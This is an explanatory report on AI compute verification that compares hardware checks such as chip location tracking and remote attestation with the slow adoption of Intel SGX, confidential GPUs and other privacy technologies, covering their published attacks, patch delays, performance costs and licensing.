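# What the slow uptake of privacy technologies predicts for hardware-based AI verification

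## The question, the technologies and how adoption is measured

Proposals for hardware-based AI verification would use the chips and servers that run AI systems to check what AI developers do with them. A chip might prove which country it is in, or what it computed. A sealed server might let an outside examiner test a model that the developer is unwilling to hand over. Governments could use such checks to enforce export rules and safety standards, and companies or states that distrust each other could use them to confirm that the other side is keeping an agreement.

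Hardware attracts regulators because it is scarce. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that data and algorithms are easy to copy, whereas chips are physical objects that a handful of companies design and make. High-end AI chips for data centres made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, so rules aimed at them could leave almost all other chips unaffected. The paper also warns that new chip features take so long to get from design to commercial production that a government would have to request them before it needs them.

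The speed of adoption therefore matters, but the checks have too short a record to forecast it from. Secure enclaves, homomorphic encryption and differential privacy are older technologies that were also meant to offer proof or protection without trust, and each took ten to twenty years to reach limited use. At that pace, a verification feature that went on sale in 2026 would reach limited use between 2036 and 2046. Whether the pace carries over depends on what held the older technologies back and whether the same things would hold back a chip that reports its location.

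### Three privacy technologies

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a part of a processor that runs code and holds data out of reach of the machine's owner and operating system. A hospital can rent a cloud server, load patient records into the enclave and expect that the cloud company's staff cannot read them. Intel brought enclaves to mass-market processors in 2015 under the name SGX (Ménétrey, Göttel and colleagues, 2022, *Attestation Mechanisms for Trusted Execution Environments Demystified*). AMD and Arm sell their own versions. Confidential computing is the commercial name for running workloads in enclaves, mostly in the cloud. Enclaves can run almost any program, but their users have to trust the hardware.

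Homomorphic encryption does not require such trust, because it lets a computer calculate on data without decrypting it. The owner sends encrypted numbers, the computer does the calculation, and the owner decrypts a result that matches what the same calculation on the plain numbers would have given. The method adds computing time and makes the data much larger. *The role of technology in governance* (McCarthy and Fourniol, 2020) judged it applicable where the calculation is known in advance and relatively simple. The paper's example was NHS Digital, the data arm of England's health service, which used a partial form of homomorphic encryption to link patient records that different teams had stripped of names.

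Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much a published result can reveal about any one person. A statistics office meets the limit by adding enough random noise to its figures that they would be nearly the same whether or not a given person was in the data. A number called the privacy budget sets how close they must be. The US Census Bureau used the technique in 2008 for OnTheMap, an online service for mapping workforce data, and announced in 2017 that it would use it to protect the 2020 census. The noise makes the figures less accurate, but McCarthy and Fourniol note that the first organisations to succeed with the method had so much data that the noise had little effect.

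Some of these technologies bear more directly on AI verification than others. O'Gara and colleagues list enclaves among the components from which designers would build the new checks, so a weakness in enclaves would also weaken the checks. Homomorphic encryption and differential privacy serve mainly as comparisons, showing how organisations respond to mathematically sound tools. GovAI's *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* draws a closer link. It argues that similar tools could support outside scrutiny and auditing of AI, and that the people building them should plan for the tools to work together before standards are fixed.

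### What the AI checks would establish

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) sorted the tools for verifying AI developers' claims into institutional, software and hardware mechanisms. Its hardware category included security features for machine-learning chips and precise measurement of computing power. Such tools are now called hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are features of AI chips or servers that report on or restrict how people use them. For example, O'Gara and colleagues describe chips that stop working without a valid licence. The three families relevant here only report on use and do not restrict it.

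Location verification means checking which country or site a chip is in. The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but smugglers keep getting round the controls. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an interview with a researcher who co-wrote a study of the problem, describes how a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and could be diverted at each sale. One way to locate a chip is to time its replies to servers in known positions. No signal travels faster than light, so the reply time sets an upper limit on the chip's distance from each server.

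When an outsider evaluates an AI model, both the developer and the evaluator have information to protect. Developers guard a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone who copies them has the model. A government testing whether a model could help somebody build a weapon also has reason to keep its test questions secret, since a developer who knew them could train the model to pass. A secure evaluation environment is a sealed computing setting in which the outsider can run the test without seeing the weights or revealing the questions to the developer.

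The remaining family covers the work a chip has done. A workload certificate is a chip-signed record of which code, data and model produced a given result. It could be used to check how much computation went into training. US Executive Order 14110, since revoked, required developers to report any system trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Such a report relies on the developer's own calculation unless the hardware can confirm it.

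### Remote attestation, step by step

All of these checks depend on first identifying the chip or the software it runs. A server timing a reply has to know that the reply came from the chip in question and not from a stand-in. Both sides of a sealed test have to know what software is running in the box. Remote attestation provides this information in a signed statement from a chip, which can be checked remotely and identifies the chip and its software. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, sets out a common vocabulary for it. The document comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the internet's technical standards. The procedure is as follows for the H100, a data-centre AI chip from the American designer NVIDIA.

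1. At the factory, the maker fixes a private signing key in the chip. NVIDIA burns a different one into the fuses of every H100. It keeps the matching public key and issues a certificate, which ties that key to a chip NVIDIA made.
2. When the machine starts, the chip computes a hash of the software it loads. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and changing a single character of the file produces a completely different one. On many machines the hashing goes in layers: permanent code in the chip hashes the start-up program, the start-up program hashes the operating system, and so on upwards.
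3. The verifier, whoever is doing the checking, sends the chip a random number that nobody could have predicted.
4. The chip signs the hash and the random number together with its private key and sends the bundle back.
5. The verifier uses the public key to check the signature, confirms that the maker's certificate covers the key, and asks whether the maker has since revoked it.
6. The verifier compares the hash with a reference value, the known-good fingerprint of the approved software. The software's publisher normally supplies it.
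7. The relying party, the person or system with something at stake, acts on the outcome. It may release a decryption key, open a connection or refuse.

The random number in the third step stops a cheat from replaying an honest answer recorded earlier. The certificate in the fifth step still requires trust in its issuer, NVIDIA. The company offers its own online service as the main way to validate an H100's report. Customers can also validate it locally, but they risk using an outdated list of revoked certificates. An American regulator might accept this, but a foreign government would have to rely on an American company's certificates for its confidence in a treaty.

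A passing result means that a genuine chip, holding an unrevoked key, reported software identical to a version on the list of reference values. That software may still be unsafe or fail to do what its publisher promises, and an approved version with a flaw passes every time. Birkholz and colleagues write of systems in a good state "for some value of 'good'", and the list defines what counts as good. The result may also be out of date. The random number shows that the chip signed after receiving it, but the hash in the signed report may date from the last restart, and the machine's state can change a moment after the signature.

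Attestation covers only the chips connected to the verifier, and this gap matters more for AI verification than for ordinary cloud computing. If a developer connects 10,000 chips and keeps another 2,000 in a different building, every signature will be valid but the verifier will miss the 2,000. Verifying a company's total computing therefore also requires an independent count of its chips.

The other gap is physical access to the device. Anyone who extracts its signing key can forge statements. Birkholz and colleagues observe that physical possession of a device makes a number of attacks possible, so a verifier may trust machines on its own premises but not machines that others own. In the usual cloud arrangement, the customer worries about the cloud company, which has a reputation to lose. In AI verification, the inspected party owns the chip, keeps it locked on its own premises and may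 have access to a state laboratory.

Commercial designers have mostly not built for that opponent. When Intel moved SGX to servers in 2021, it raised the memory available to enclaves from 128 megabytes to 512 gigabytes but, as Ménétrey and colleagues report, gave up the protection against physical tampering with that memory. NVIDIA leaves the H100's main memory unencrypted because it considers memory in the same package as the processor safe from "everyday physical attack tools". That judgement is reasonable for a data centre guarding against ordinary thieves.

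### Available, activated, relied on

A technology with this many steps can stop spreading at any of them, so the word "adopted" can mislead. It helps to separate three stages. A feature is available when it ships, activated when someone switches it on, and relied on when someone bases a decision on it.

Suppose a company fills a data centre with 10,000 H100s and runs them as delivered. Every chip contains the signing key and the circuits for confidential computing, but NVIDIA describes operation with those features off as standard, and a reply in *Userguide to get started with H100 GPUs?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, gives "disabled" as the default. Adoption is 100% if measured by chips that have the feature and 0% if measured by chips that use it. If the operator then switches the feature on everywhere but no customer ever looks at an attestation report, activation rises to 100%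 while reliance stays at zero. In either case, the company could answer yes to a survey that asks whether it "uses" confidential computing.

Even availability must be measured carefully, because a component may have a feature that can't be turned on without the right companion hardware. An H100 can run in confidential mode only with a processor that has its own enclaves. When NVIDIA first released the software, the processors that qualified were certain AMD server processors and an Intel line that offered the function only to select customers.

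The stages also move at different speeds. Availability depends on how quickly equipment is replaced, so the relevant measure is the installed base, meaning all the AI chips in use at a given time, weighted by their computing power. Activation can change on machines that people already own. During a public trial of a video game, the share of players with Secure Boot switched on rose from 62.5% to 92.5%, according to *Battlefield 6*, a post by EA_Leeuw, a community manager at the game's publisher, Electronic Arts. Secure Boot is a start-up protection built into most PCs.

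Reliance is the hardest stage to observe, and the best data on it come from phones. Google offers Android developers a service that attests to the state of a user's phone and app. The current version, Play Integrity, replaced SafetyNet, which Google shut down in January 2025. MacDonald and Herwig (2026), in *AttestLens*, collected 125,421 Android apps in April 2025 and searched their code for traces of either service. They found none in roughly 90% of the apps. Of the 12,847 banking apps, 10.3% had traces of at least one, and three-quarters of those referred only to the defunct SafetyNet.

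MacDonald and Herwig infer that these banking apps either did not depend on SafetyNet for anything central or let users through when the check failed. However, they looked only for Google's two services, so a bank that uses another vendor's check counts as using none. They also identified banking apps by the word "bank" in the app's internal name and took the latest version of each, however old, so the sample can include abandoned apps. Despite these limits, the inference holds for any app that still works, because an app that keeps working without the check was not relying on it. Any AI verification scheme can be tested in the same way, by asking who would refuse what if the attestation failed.

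### Technical and institutional barriers

Forecasts depend on why a technology stalled at a given stage. A technical barrier would remain even if every party wanted the mechanism and paid for it. An institutional barrier is a problem of incentives, law, standards, skills or trust that remains even though the technology works. Research money can remove a technical barrier but does little for a feature that works and is left switched off.

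Whether a customer could pay to remove a barrier largely decides whether it counts as technical or as a matter of incentives. When a homomorphic calculation would take so long that no budget could cover it, the barrier is technical. A customer could usually afford confidential computing on the H100. NVIDIA measured no loss in the chip's raw computing speed, but traffic between the chip and the main processor, which has to be encrypted, ran at only about 4 gigabytes per second. Jobs that compute a great deal on little input barely slow down, so a customer who declines the feature for those jobs is declining to pay a modest price, and the barrier is one of incentives. For jobs that move a lot of data, the same limit starts to look technical. Lead time also counts as technical, because money shortens it only somewhat and a feature missing from today's chips will be missing for as long as they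 run.

Some barriers are mixed because an institution can make up for what the technology lacks. O'Gara and colleagues call for research on protection against physical attack by opponents up to the level of states. If engineers could build tamper-proof hardware, which resists opening or disables itself, a verifier could leave it in a rival's data centre. Tamper-evident hardware is cheaper, but it only shows that somebody opened it. The verifier therefore has to send people to look, which makes an agreement harder to negotiate.

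Interested parties also disagree about which kind of barrier they face. The Chip Security Act, a US bill, would require location checks on exported AI chips. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, opposed it and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsors the bill, says NVIDIA's representatives told him privately that the company could do the tracking. NVIDIA put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment. Because Foster wants to pass the bill and the association wants to protect its members, neither statement settles whether the tracking is feasible. This is a reason to classify barriers by what engineers have built and measured,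 and to discount either side's claims that something is impossible or easy.

### Forecasting from past cases

Reference-class forecasting starts from how similar undertakings turned out and only then considers the details of the new one. The idea comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. *From Nobel Prize to project management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) sets out the procedure, which is to identify a class of comparable past cases, establish the distribution of their outcomes, and place the new case within it.

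Kahneman illustrates this with a team he belonged to that was writing a school curriculum in Israel. The members guessed that they needed between 18 and 30 months. Then a colleague asked the team's curriculum expert how long comparable teams had taken. He recalled that about 40% had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. The team carried on and finished eight years later, and schools rarely used the curriculum. Until he was asked, the expert had not thought to apply what he knew about other teams to his own project.

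The method's first step, finding the right reference class, is difficult for AI verification. Flyvbjerg concedes that this step is harder for new and unfamiliar technologies, and a handful of privacy technologies can give a rough range but not a real statistical distribution. The choice of cases can also determine the forecast. Enclaves, homomorphic encryption and differential privacy resemble AI verification in what they promise, but they are also well known for having spread slowly, so a forecaster who consults only them will predict slow uptake whatever the merits. A forecaster who instead chose, for example, security features that a powerful company or regulator made compulsory would find cases that spread in a few years.

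The bias can also run the other way, because all three privacy technologies reached some use, while tools that nobody adopted leave little trace. In Kahneman's story, such failures made up 40% of the reference class. The delay is also much longer when counted from the first mathematical proof than from the first product on sale, and the AI mechanisms are at different points between the two.

*Reference class forecasting* (Conversable Economist, 2023) reproduces remarks in which Kahneman, deferring to Flyvbjerg as the expert, guessed that Flyvbjerg would advise choosing more than one reference class and comparing the results. If the results agree, the forecast is probably about right, and if they disagree, "you need to do some more thinking". For hardware checks on AI, that thinking has to start with what separates the technologies that spread in a few years from those that took ten or twenty.

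## Intel SGX: enclaves that shipped in ordinary computers

In 2015, Intel began including SGX (Software Guard Extensions) in its sixth-generation Core processors, which put enclaves in ordinary desktops and laptops without buyers having to choose them. About six years later, Intel was leaving SGX out of new consumer chips while expanding it on servers. SGX had already reached people's homes by then, so whatever stopped it on PCs took effect after the first stage of adoption.

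### How an enclave works, and why programs had to change

An SGX enclave is an encrypted region of memory inside an otherwise ordinary program. The design assumes that the operating system, the start-up firmware and any software that manages virtual machines may be malicious. It trusts only the processor and a few helper enclaves that Intel writes and signs.

This makes an enclave awkward to program. It can't directly call the operating system to read a file or open a network connection, because a hostile operating system could return false results. It has to leave protected mode, let the ordinary part of the program make the request, and check the result. Outside code can enter the enclave only at points the developer defined in advance. Most existing software wasn't divided into protected and ordinary parts, so developers had to decide which code handled secrets, separate it and rewrite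 it. If they divided the program badly, hostile software outside could make the enclave leak its data.

The same rules applied to every library the enclave's code used. In *Building and Maintaining a Third-Party Library Supply Chain*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2020) describe the effort this required at Baidu, the Chinese internet company where they worked. Between April 2018 and September 2019 they adapted 159 libraries written in the programming language Rust. For 114 of those, they first had to adapt at least one other library. They called high development and maintenance cost "one of the major obstacles" to using enclaves in production.

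### Small memory and a single gatekeeper

In the first version of SGX, all the enclaves on a machine shared 128 megabytes of protected memory, and Ménétrey and colleagues put the usable part at 93.5 megabytes on most chips. A program that needed more had to swap encrypted pages in and out of ordinary memory, which slowed it down. Developers also could not add memory to an enclave after creating it. *Abstraction of Trusted Execution Environments as the Missing Layer* (Michaud, Ramezanian and colleagues, 2025) dates the announcement of a second version, which removed that limit, to 2019.

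Remote attestation depended on Intel at every step. The chip obtained its signing key from an Intel server. The relying party forwarded an enclave's signed statements to Intel's attestation service, because Intel held the public keys needed to check them. Using the service in a finished product required a commercial licence from Intel. The signature scheme, called EPID, let a chip sign as an anonymous member of a group. This protected PC owners from tracking, but in the scheme's strictest privacy mode a verifier who caught a forged statement could not tell which chip's key had leaked.

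Other companies had to wait years for parts of the system. HardenedVault, a security company critical of the design, reports in its *Intel SGX deprecation review* (2022) that third-party attestation became available to smaller customers in December 2018, more than three years after launch. In April 2016, Intel first offered its SGX code to the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that most cloud servers run. They did not accept it until February 2021, partly because they worried about what a malicious enclave could do to the kernel.

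### Three uses that mattered

Signal, the encrypted messaging app, put an SGX enclave on its own server and let its users check it, reversing the arrangement Intel had first planned. *Technology preview*, by Signal's founder, Moxie Marlinspike (moxie0, 2017), explains that Intel designed SGX for copy protection, with the enclave on the viewer's PC and a film company checking it remotely.

Signal used SGX for contact discovery, which means finding out which people in a new user's address book also use Signal, preferably without showing Signal the address book. The app had been sending hashes of the phone numbers, but there are so few possible phone numbers that anyone can hash them all and look up the matches. With SGX, the phone requests an attestation from the enclave and compares the enclave's fingerprint with that of Signal's published source code. The phone sends the contacts only if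 the fingerprints match, so it relies on the attestation in the full sense.

Moving the lookup into an enclave was not enough to make it private. The operating system cannot read an enclave's memory, but it can see which addresses the enclave uses and could work out from them whom the user had asked about. The list of registered users was also too large to fit in the 128 megabytes of protected memory. Signal's engineers therefore had the enclave go through the entire list for every batch of requests, so its memory accesses revealed almost nothing. They judged the result fast enough for more than a billion users. A few good engineers could overcome the early limits, but they had to invent a new way to build a lookup table.

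Signal later used SGX for account recovery as well (Cryptography Engineering, 2020), and its contact discovery still runs on SGX machines in Microsoft's Azure cloud. In 2026 researchers at V12, a security firm, found two serious flaws in the contact discovery service. According to CyberInsider, either would have let a malicious server operator extract the enclave's private key and decrypt users' queries. The flaws were in Signal's own code, so a phone checking the enclave would still have confirmed that it was running the expected software. Signal has fixed both.

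The main use of SGX on PCs was playing Ultra HD Blu-ray discs. The format's licensing rules require hardware-enforced protection of the video during playback, and in October 2021 a moderator on CyberLink's forum wrote that SGX was the only such protection available. CyberLink makes PowerDVD, the only software licensed to play the discs on a PC. The program shipped without decryption keys and downloaded them once the PC had passed an attestation. Film studios thus relied on SGX to guard their keys on PCs whose owners might pirate the films.

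Cloud companies came third. Intel's editorial on joining the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group founded in 2019, listed services from Microsoft Azure, IBM, Baidu, Alibaba and Equinix. These ran on the Xeon E-2100, a processor for small servers. SGX did not reach mainstream multi-processor servers until 2021. In *Rising to the Challenge*, from early 2022, Intel vice president Rao named customers such as the insurer Swiss Re and the University of California, San Francisco, which had used an SGX service to test medical AI on other institutions' data without exposing patient records. Rao gave no figures for how much work ran in enclaves, and a seller's list of customers cannot show that they were typical. Signal's continued use of Azure is better evidence because Signal does not sell SGX hardware.

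### What leaked, and how long the fixes took

From 2018 onwards, researchers repeatedly extracted secrets from enclaves. The survey *SoK: SGX.Fail*, by van Schaik, Seto and colleagues, sorts the published attacks by what the attacker gained. Some revealed only which parts of memory an enclave used, and developers could defend against these by writing their code carefully. Others exposed the contents of that memory, and only Intel could fix them. The worst attacks exposed the key that a machine uses to sign attestations. *SGAxe* describes an attack that extracted this key and let the attacker pass off fake enclaves as genuine, so one compromised machine could defeat checks made from anywhere.

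The earliest SGX chips were affected most. Between 2018 and 2022, Intel had to issue fixes for these chips for eight of the vulnerabilities in the survey, and it had stopped supporting them by the time another appeared in 2023. Newer chips were immune to many of the old attacks but not to all the new ones. In April 2026, Intel (2026) reported that a researcher claimed to have found a key that unlocks the SGX keys of individual Gemini Lake processors, some of which were already past regular servicing.

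Intel designed SGX so that it would not rely on the operating system for updates, so each fix had to arrive in an update to the BIOS, the firmware that starts the computer. PC and motherboard makers prepare those updates separately for each model. Van Schaik and colleagues collected the BIOS updates of six manufacturers and looked for fixes to six well-known vulnerabilities. The typical manufacturer took 52 days after disclosure to cover half its affected products. HP was quickest at 25 days and Lenovo slowest at 125. These figures understate the delay because they are calculated as if every product eventually received a fix, and they measure only the time until the manufacturer offered it. Owners then had to install the update by hand, and many probably never did.

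Microsoft was faster, delivering Intel's fix for three of the six vulnerabilities through Windows within a week. But Windows loads such fixes too late during start-up to change the chip's attestation, which would still show the machine as out of date.

The opposite error, trusting vulnerable machines, was more dangerous. On 9 August 2022 Intel disclosed flaws that let attackers read enclave data, but its attestation service kept rating affected machines as fully trusted. Intel planned to stop this by 7 March 2023, almost seven months later. After van Schaik and colleagues told Intel what they had been able to do in the meantime, it moved the date forward to 29 November 2022 for some machines and to January 2023 for popular servers and desktops.

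The researchers broke the Secret Network, a blockchain that used SGX to keep its users' transactions private and had a market value of about $150 million in October 2022. They bought a server with one of the affected processors, joined the network as an ordinary participant and passed the attestation. They then extracted a master key that had not changed since the network's launch. With it they could have read every private transaction ever made on the network, although they decrypted only their own. The network moved to a new key, but it could not make the old transactions private again.

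Intel had reasons for going slowly. Its guidance on grace periods for attestation warns that marking machines out of date immediately could cut off a large share of a service's users. In another case from 2022, Intel postponed enforcement to as late as April 2023, citing feedback from partners and unresolved faults on some products (Sahira_Intel, *Change to Planned Attestation Service (EPID) Enforcement Date for recent microcode/software updates*).

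Companies that used SGX faced the same choice, and CyberLink put its customers' convenience first. PowerDVD accepted PCs that Intel's attestation service had marked as out of date, which left the studios' films less protected than the technology allowed. Van Schaik and colleagues took the attestation key from one such PC, used it to obtain the film keys from CyberLink's server, and played an Ultra HD disc in a different player on a computer without SGX.

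### Withdrawal from consumer chips

Intel announced the end of consumer SGX quietly, in technical documents. In January 2022, gHacks' *Intel's dropping of SGX prevents Ultra HD Blu-Ray playback on PCs* reported that the datasheets for 11th- and 12th-generation Core desktop processors listed SGX as deprecated. Rao said Intel had moved its PC security plans to "purpose-built security technologies" that suited its partners and the way people use PCs, and described SGX on Xeon servers as "full steam ahead".

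After the change, a new PC could not play discs that an older one could. CyberLink advised customers to stay with 7th to 10th generation processors and to check that SGX would still work before they updated Windows or their Intel drivers, so the updates that their security depended on might also stop their films from playing. This advice conflicted with a recommendation from Intel, passed on in Dell's *PowerDVD unable to play UHD-BD video*, not to use SGX on its Comet Lake processors, which belong to the 10th generation. PowerDVD dropped Ultra HD Blu-ray altogether in January 2024, according to a post by whatever_gong82 in *Cyberlink has removed 4K UHD Blu-ray support*.

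On 2 April 2025 Intel shut down the attestation service that its consumer chips had used. Intel said that many of the products were past the end of their servicing lives and that it wanted to focus on newer ones. Enclaves on an old PC still run, but they can no longer be verified through the service. Someone installing an old copy of PowerDVD would presumably be unable to download the keys it needs. Intel (2026) also expected to stop updating its SGX software for Windows by the end of 2026, but to keep updating it for Linux.

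On servers, by contrast, Intel enlarged SGX's enclave memory and let customers run their own attestation infrastructure, using a scheme called DCAP. In 2025, researchers exploited the server version's lack of protection against physical tampering by tapping the memory bus. SGX still shipped in Xeon 6 processors that year, and *Intel TDX Demystified* (Cheng, Ozga and colleagues, 2023) explains that TDX, Intel's newer protection for whole virtual machines, relies on SGX for its attestation.

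### SGX on the three stages

There seems to be no public count of PCs that ever had SGX switched on. Tom's Hardware's *Alder Lake Systems Can't Play UHD Blu-rays* describes past problems that kept SGX from running on sixth-generation systems and continued in the seventh generation, so owners who wanted SGX could not always use it. The table shows the situation in each period.

| Period | Available | Activated | Relied on |
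|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–2016 | New consumer PCs | Unreliable on some early machines | Little beyond trials |
| 2017–2018 | PCs | Servers at Signal, PCs of some film owners | Signal's contact discovery, Ultra HD Blu-ray |
| 2019–2020 | PCs and small servers | Several cloud services | As before, plus Signal's account recovery and the Secret Network |
| 2021–2022 | Mainstream servers, but no longer new consumer PCs | Easier on Linux from February 2021 | Signal, cloud customers, film owners with older PCs |
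| 2023–2026 | Servers | Mostly in clouds | Signal, cloud customers, attestation for TDX |

SGX became available on PCs within one product generation, but little besides a single film-playing program ever relied on it there. It reached servers later and on fewer machines, but people built services on it that are still running after nine years.

### Why it failed on PCs

One technical explanation is that Intel gave up on SGX because it leaked secrets and was hard to program. The leaks were serious, and spending money did not eliminate them. Van Schaik and colleagues describe full protection against attacks through a chip's power supply as an open research problem.

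However, the leaks affected servers too, and Intel kept SGX there. In 2021, Intel sold a processor design called Rocket Lake both as an 11th-generation Core chip for desktops and as the Xeon E-2300 for small servers. It removed SGX from the desktop version and kept it in the Xeon. The researchers broke the Secret Network using a machine with a Xeon from that series. If insecurity had been the deciding reason, Intel would have had at least as much cause to remove SGX from servers, where customers kept more valuable secrets.

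The difficulty of programming doesn't explain the slow uptake well either, since Baidu and Signal both did the work and got working enclaves. The obstacle was mostly one of incentives, in the sense that a willing customer could buy a way past it. The memory limit was a technical barrier until Intel removed it for the customers it wanted to keep.

The institutional explanation is that too few PC owners or software companies needed SGX. PC buyers gained almost nothing from it, because its main use was to stop them from copying studios' films. Even that use was small, since few PCs still had a disc drive, as What Hi-Fi?'s *Intel discontinues support for UHD Blu-ray discs in its newest PC chips* pointed out. HardenedVault reports that Intel gave market reasons for its decision. The different treatment of desktop and server chips supports Intel's account, although a company would rather cite the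 market than admit that its product was insecure.

Developers may have avoided SGX on PCs because they expected it to leak, but the dates suggest that this was not the main reason for its low uptake. Foreshadow, the first attack in the survey to expose both an enclave's memory and its attestation keys, became public in August 2018, when SGX had already been on sale for three years without attracting many PC applications. Intel's licence requirement and its delay in opening attestation to smaller companies probably did more to limit uptake in those years. When smaller companies could run their own attestation, in December 2018, SGX was no longer considered unbreakable.

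Insecurity still mattered more on PCs than in clouds because PCs belonged to the users themselves. A cloud company employs people to install BIOS updates, while someone who buys a film may not know what a BIOS is, and a pirate has good reason to leave the computer unpatched. The PC record is the closer precedent for AI verification, where the inspected party also owns the chip, even though AI chips sit in data centres. AI developers have the staff to update their machines, but a developer intent on cheating would have the same reason as the pirate not to.

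Dependence on a single vendor also affected the two markets differently. Intel acknowledges that data-centre customers moved to DCAP because it gave them more control and less reliance on Intel's infrastructure. Cheng and colleagues note that these customers must still trust Intel's certificate service, but they were valuable enough for Intel to change the design. CyberLink and its customers had no such influence and no second supplier, so they lost the feature when Intel changed its plans. Intel closed the consumer attestation service less than ten years after the first SGX chips went on sale, though no technical obstacle forced it to. NVIDIA is now in the position Intel held, because it controls attestation for its own AI chips. An agreement that depended on NVIDIA's service would need a commitment to keep it running for as long as the chips stay in use.

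## Confidential virtual machines and confidential GPUs

With SGX, developers had to work out which part of a program handled secrets and move that part into an enclave. AMD and Intel later removed this work by protecting a whole virtual machine. A virtual machine is a software imitation of a computer, with its own operating system, and cloud companies run many of them on one server. The program that manages them, called the hypervisor, can normally read all their memory. AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX encrypt each virtual machine's memory with keys that the hypervisor never holds. A customer can therefore run an operating system, a database and old accounting software in a protected virtual machine without rewriting any of them.

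AMD introduced SEV-SNP with its third generation of EPYC server processors in 2021. Intel followed with TDX on its Xeon processors in 2023, at first through a few cloud companies.

Moving from SGX enclaves to confidential virtual machines made programming easier but verification harder. An SGX enclave contains only the code its developer chose to put there, so a careful reader could review all of it. A confidential virtual machine contains an entire operating system, and its fingerprint can change with every security update, so a verifier needs an up-to-date reference value for all of that software.

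### Extending the protection to AI chips

Most AI computation runs on GPUs, which have their own memory, so protecting the main processor was not enough. NVIDIA's confidential mode encrypts the traffic between the GPU and a confidential virtual machine, and the two form one protected area. A remote customer then checks two signed statements, one from the processor and one from the GPU.

NVIDIA's H100 went on sale in 2022. *Confidential Compute*, the company's running list of posts on the subject, dates early access to the chip's confidential mode to July 2023 and general access to April 2024.

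| Date | What customers could protect |
|---|---|
| April 2024 | One H100 per virtual machine |
| April 2025 | Eight H100s or H200s together, without encryption on the links between them |
| August 2025 | One Blackwell B200 per virtual machine |
| By July 2026 | Eight Blackwell GPUs together, with encrypted links |
| From autumn 2026 (planned) | A rack of 72 Rubin GPUs |

NVIDIA advertises that moving into an enclave requires no code changes, although it limits this claim to "many supported workloads" on the same web page. The August 2025 release notes (NVIDIA, 2025) list dozens of programming functions that did not work in confidential mode. Ordinary programs for running a language model avoid most of these functions, but the programs may run slowly until someone adapts them.

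### What protection costs

Estimates of the slowdown range from about 1% to more than 100%. NVIDIA's own test, reported in *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*, produced some of the lowest. The company ran a large language model on Blackwell B300 chips with software it had helped to tune, and throughput fell by 1.0% to 7.5%.

Three other sets of measurements come from people at companies that build on the technology: *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026), *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* (Verma and Drean, 2026), and *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026). These companies would like the performance overhead to look small, so their high figures are more credible than their low ones.

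| Measured by | Work | Loss with protection on |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | Running a model, tuned software | 1.0–7.5% of throughput |
| Asad and Grunseid | Running models, tuned software | About 1–3% of throughput |
| Asad and Grunseid | Running models, software as shipped | 30–40% |
| Yin and Wang | Running models | 13–27% of throughput |
| Verma and Drean | Running models | Delay between words up by 1% to over 100% |
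| Asad and Grunseid | Training on eight GPUs | 10–13% |
| Verma and Drean | Fine-tuning on eight GPUs | 18–32% of throughput |

Most of the spread comes from how often the main processor and the GPU have to communicate. As on the H100, arithmetic inside the GPU runs at almost full speed, but every instruction from the processor crosses an encrypted channel, which Asad and Grunseid found added about 12 millionths of a second each time. They simulated one step of text generation, which took about 181 instructions. Protection made the step take 2.41 times as long when the processor sent the instructions one by one, but only 1.04 times as long when it recorded the sequence in advance and replayed it with a single command. Programmers can therefore remove most of the slowdown in running a model, and by mid-2026 NVIDIA and others had done so for some popular software.

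Training is harder to speed up because the GPUs must keep exchanging partial results. The two training estimates differ partly because they cover different jobs. Verma and Drean measured fine-tuning, which adjusts an already trained model. The performance loss was 18–21% when the job updated the whole model and 30–32% when it updated only a small add-on, because fixed overhead takes up a larger share of each step when there is less arithmetic to do.

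They also disagree about the cause. Asad and Grunseid attribute the entire loss to encrypted traffic between GPUs. Verma and Drean found nearly the same delay per exchange on the older H200, which does not encrypt that traffic, and suspect that the delay comes from a fixed set-up step in NVIDIA's closed firmware. If they are right, only NVIDIA can remove the delay.

A loss of 10% on a cluster of 100,000 chips is like leaving 10,000 of them idle, which few developers would accept without a strong reason. All of these tests took place inside a single server, whereas developers train the largest models on thousands of servers. NVIDIA's 2025 release notes list confidential mode as incompatible with GPUDirect RDMA, which lets GPUs in different servers exchange data without passing it through the main processors. Asad and Grunseid did not measure traffic between servers, which they describe as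 structurally harder to protect. Yin and Wang, writing in May 2026, also found a remaining gap in attestation for the links between GPUs.

Running a model confidentially mostly requires good software, which a customer can pay for. But confidential training across a large cluster still faces a technical barrier, and a rule based on total computation would need to measure training.

### Off unless the customer turns it on

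Confidential computing is still optional on NVIDIA's newest chips, and the company tells customers to identify the workloads that need it and turn it on for those. In NVIDIA's profile *Vidhya Krishnan*, a lead hardware architect for the feature hopes it will become "the default mode of deployment". When NVIDIA (2026) announced full production of the Rubin generation, it described confidential computing as part of the design but did not claim that machines arrive with it on. The company named eleven cloud companies that "are adopting" the feature, including Microsoft Azure and CoreWeave, but did not give the share of their chips that run with it.

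Commercial use of confidential computing also requires a paid licence under NVIDIA's terms of September 2026 (NVIDIA, 2026), and only development is free. Intel put a similar condition on SGX attestation. This barrier is purely institutional, so it is easier to remove than one that requires redesigning chips. A government that required attestation from AI developers could pay the fee or require NVIDIA to drop it.

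The terms also leave NVIDIA in charge of attestation, since it both publishes the reference values and runs the checking service. A company that builds a product on the feature may not stop its users from going to NVIDIA directly, which helps outsiders. The terms let NVIDIA collect the IP address and unique identity of a chip that uses the service, so it may already know roughly where some of its chips are.

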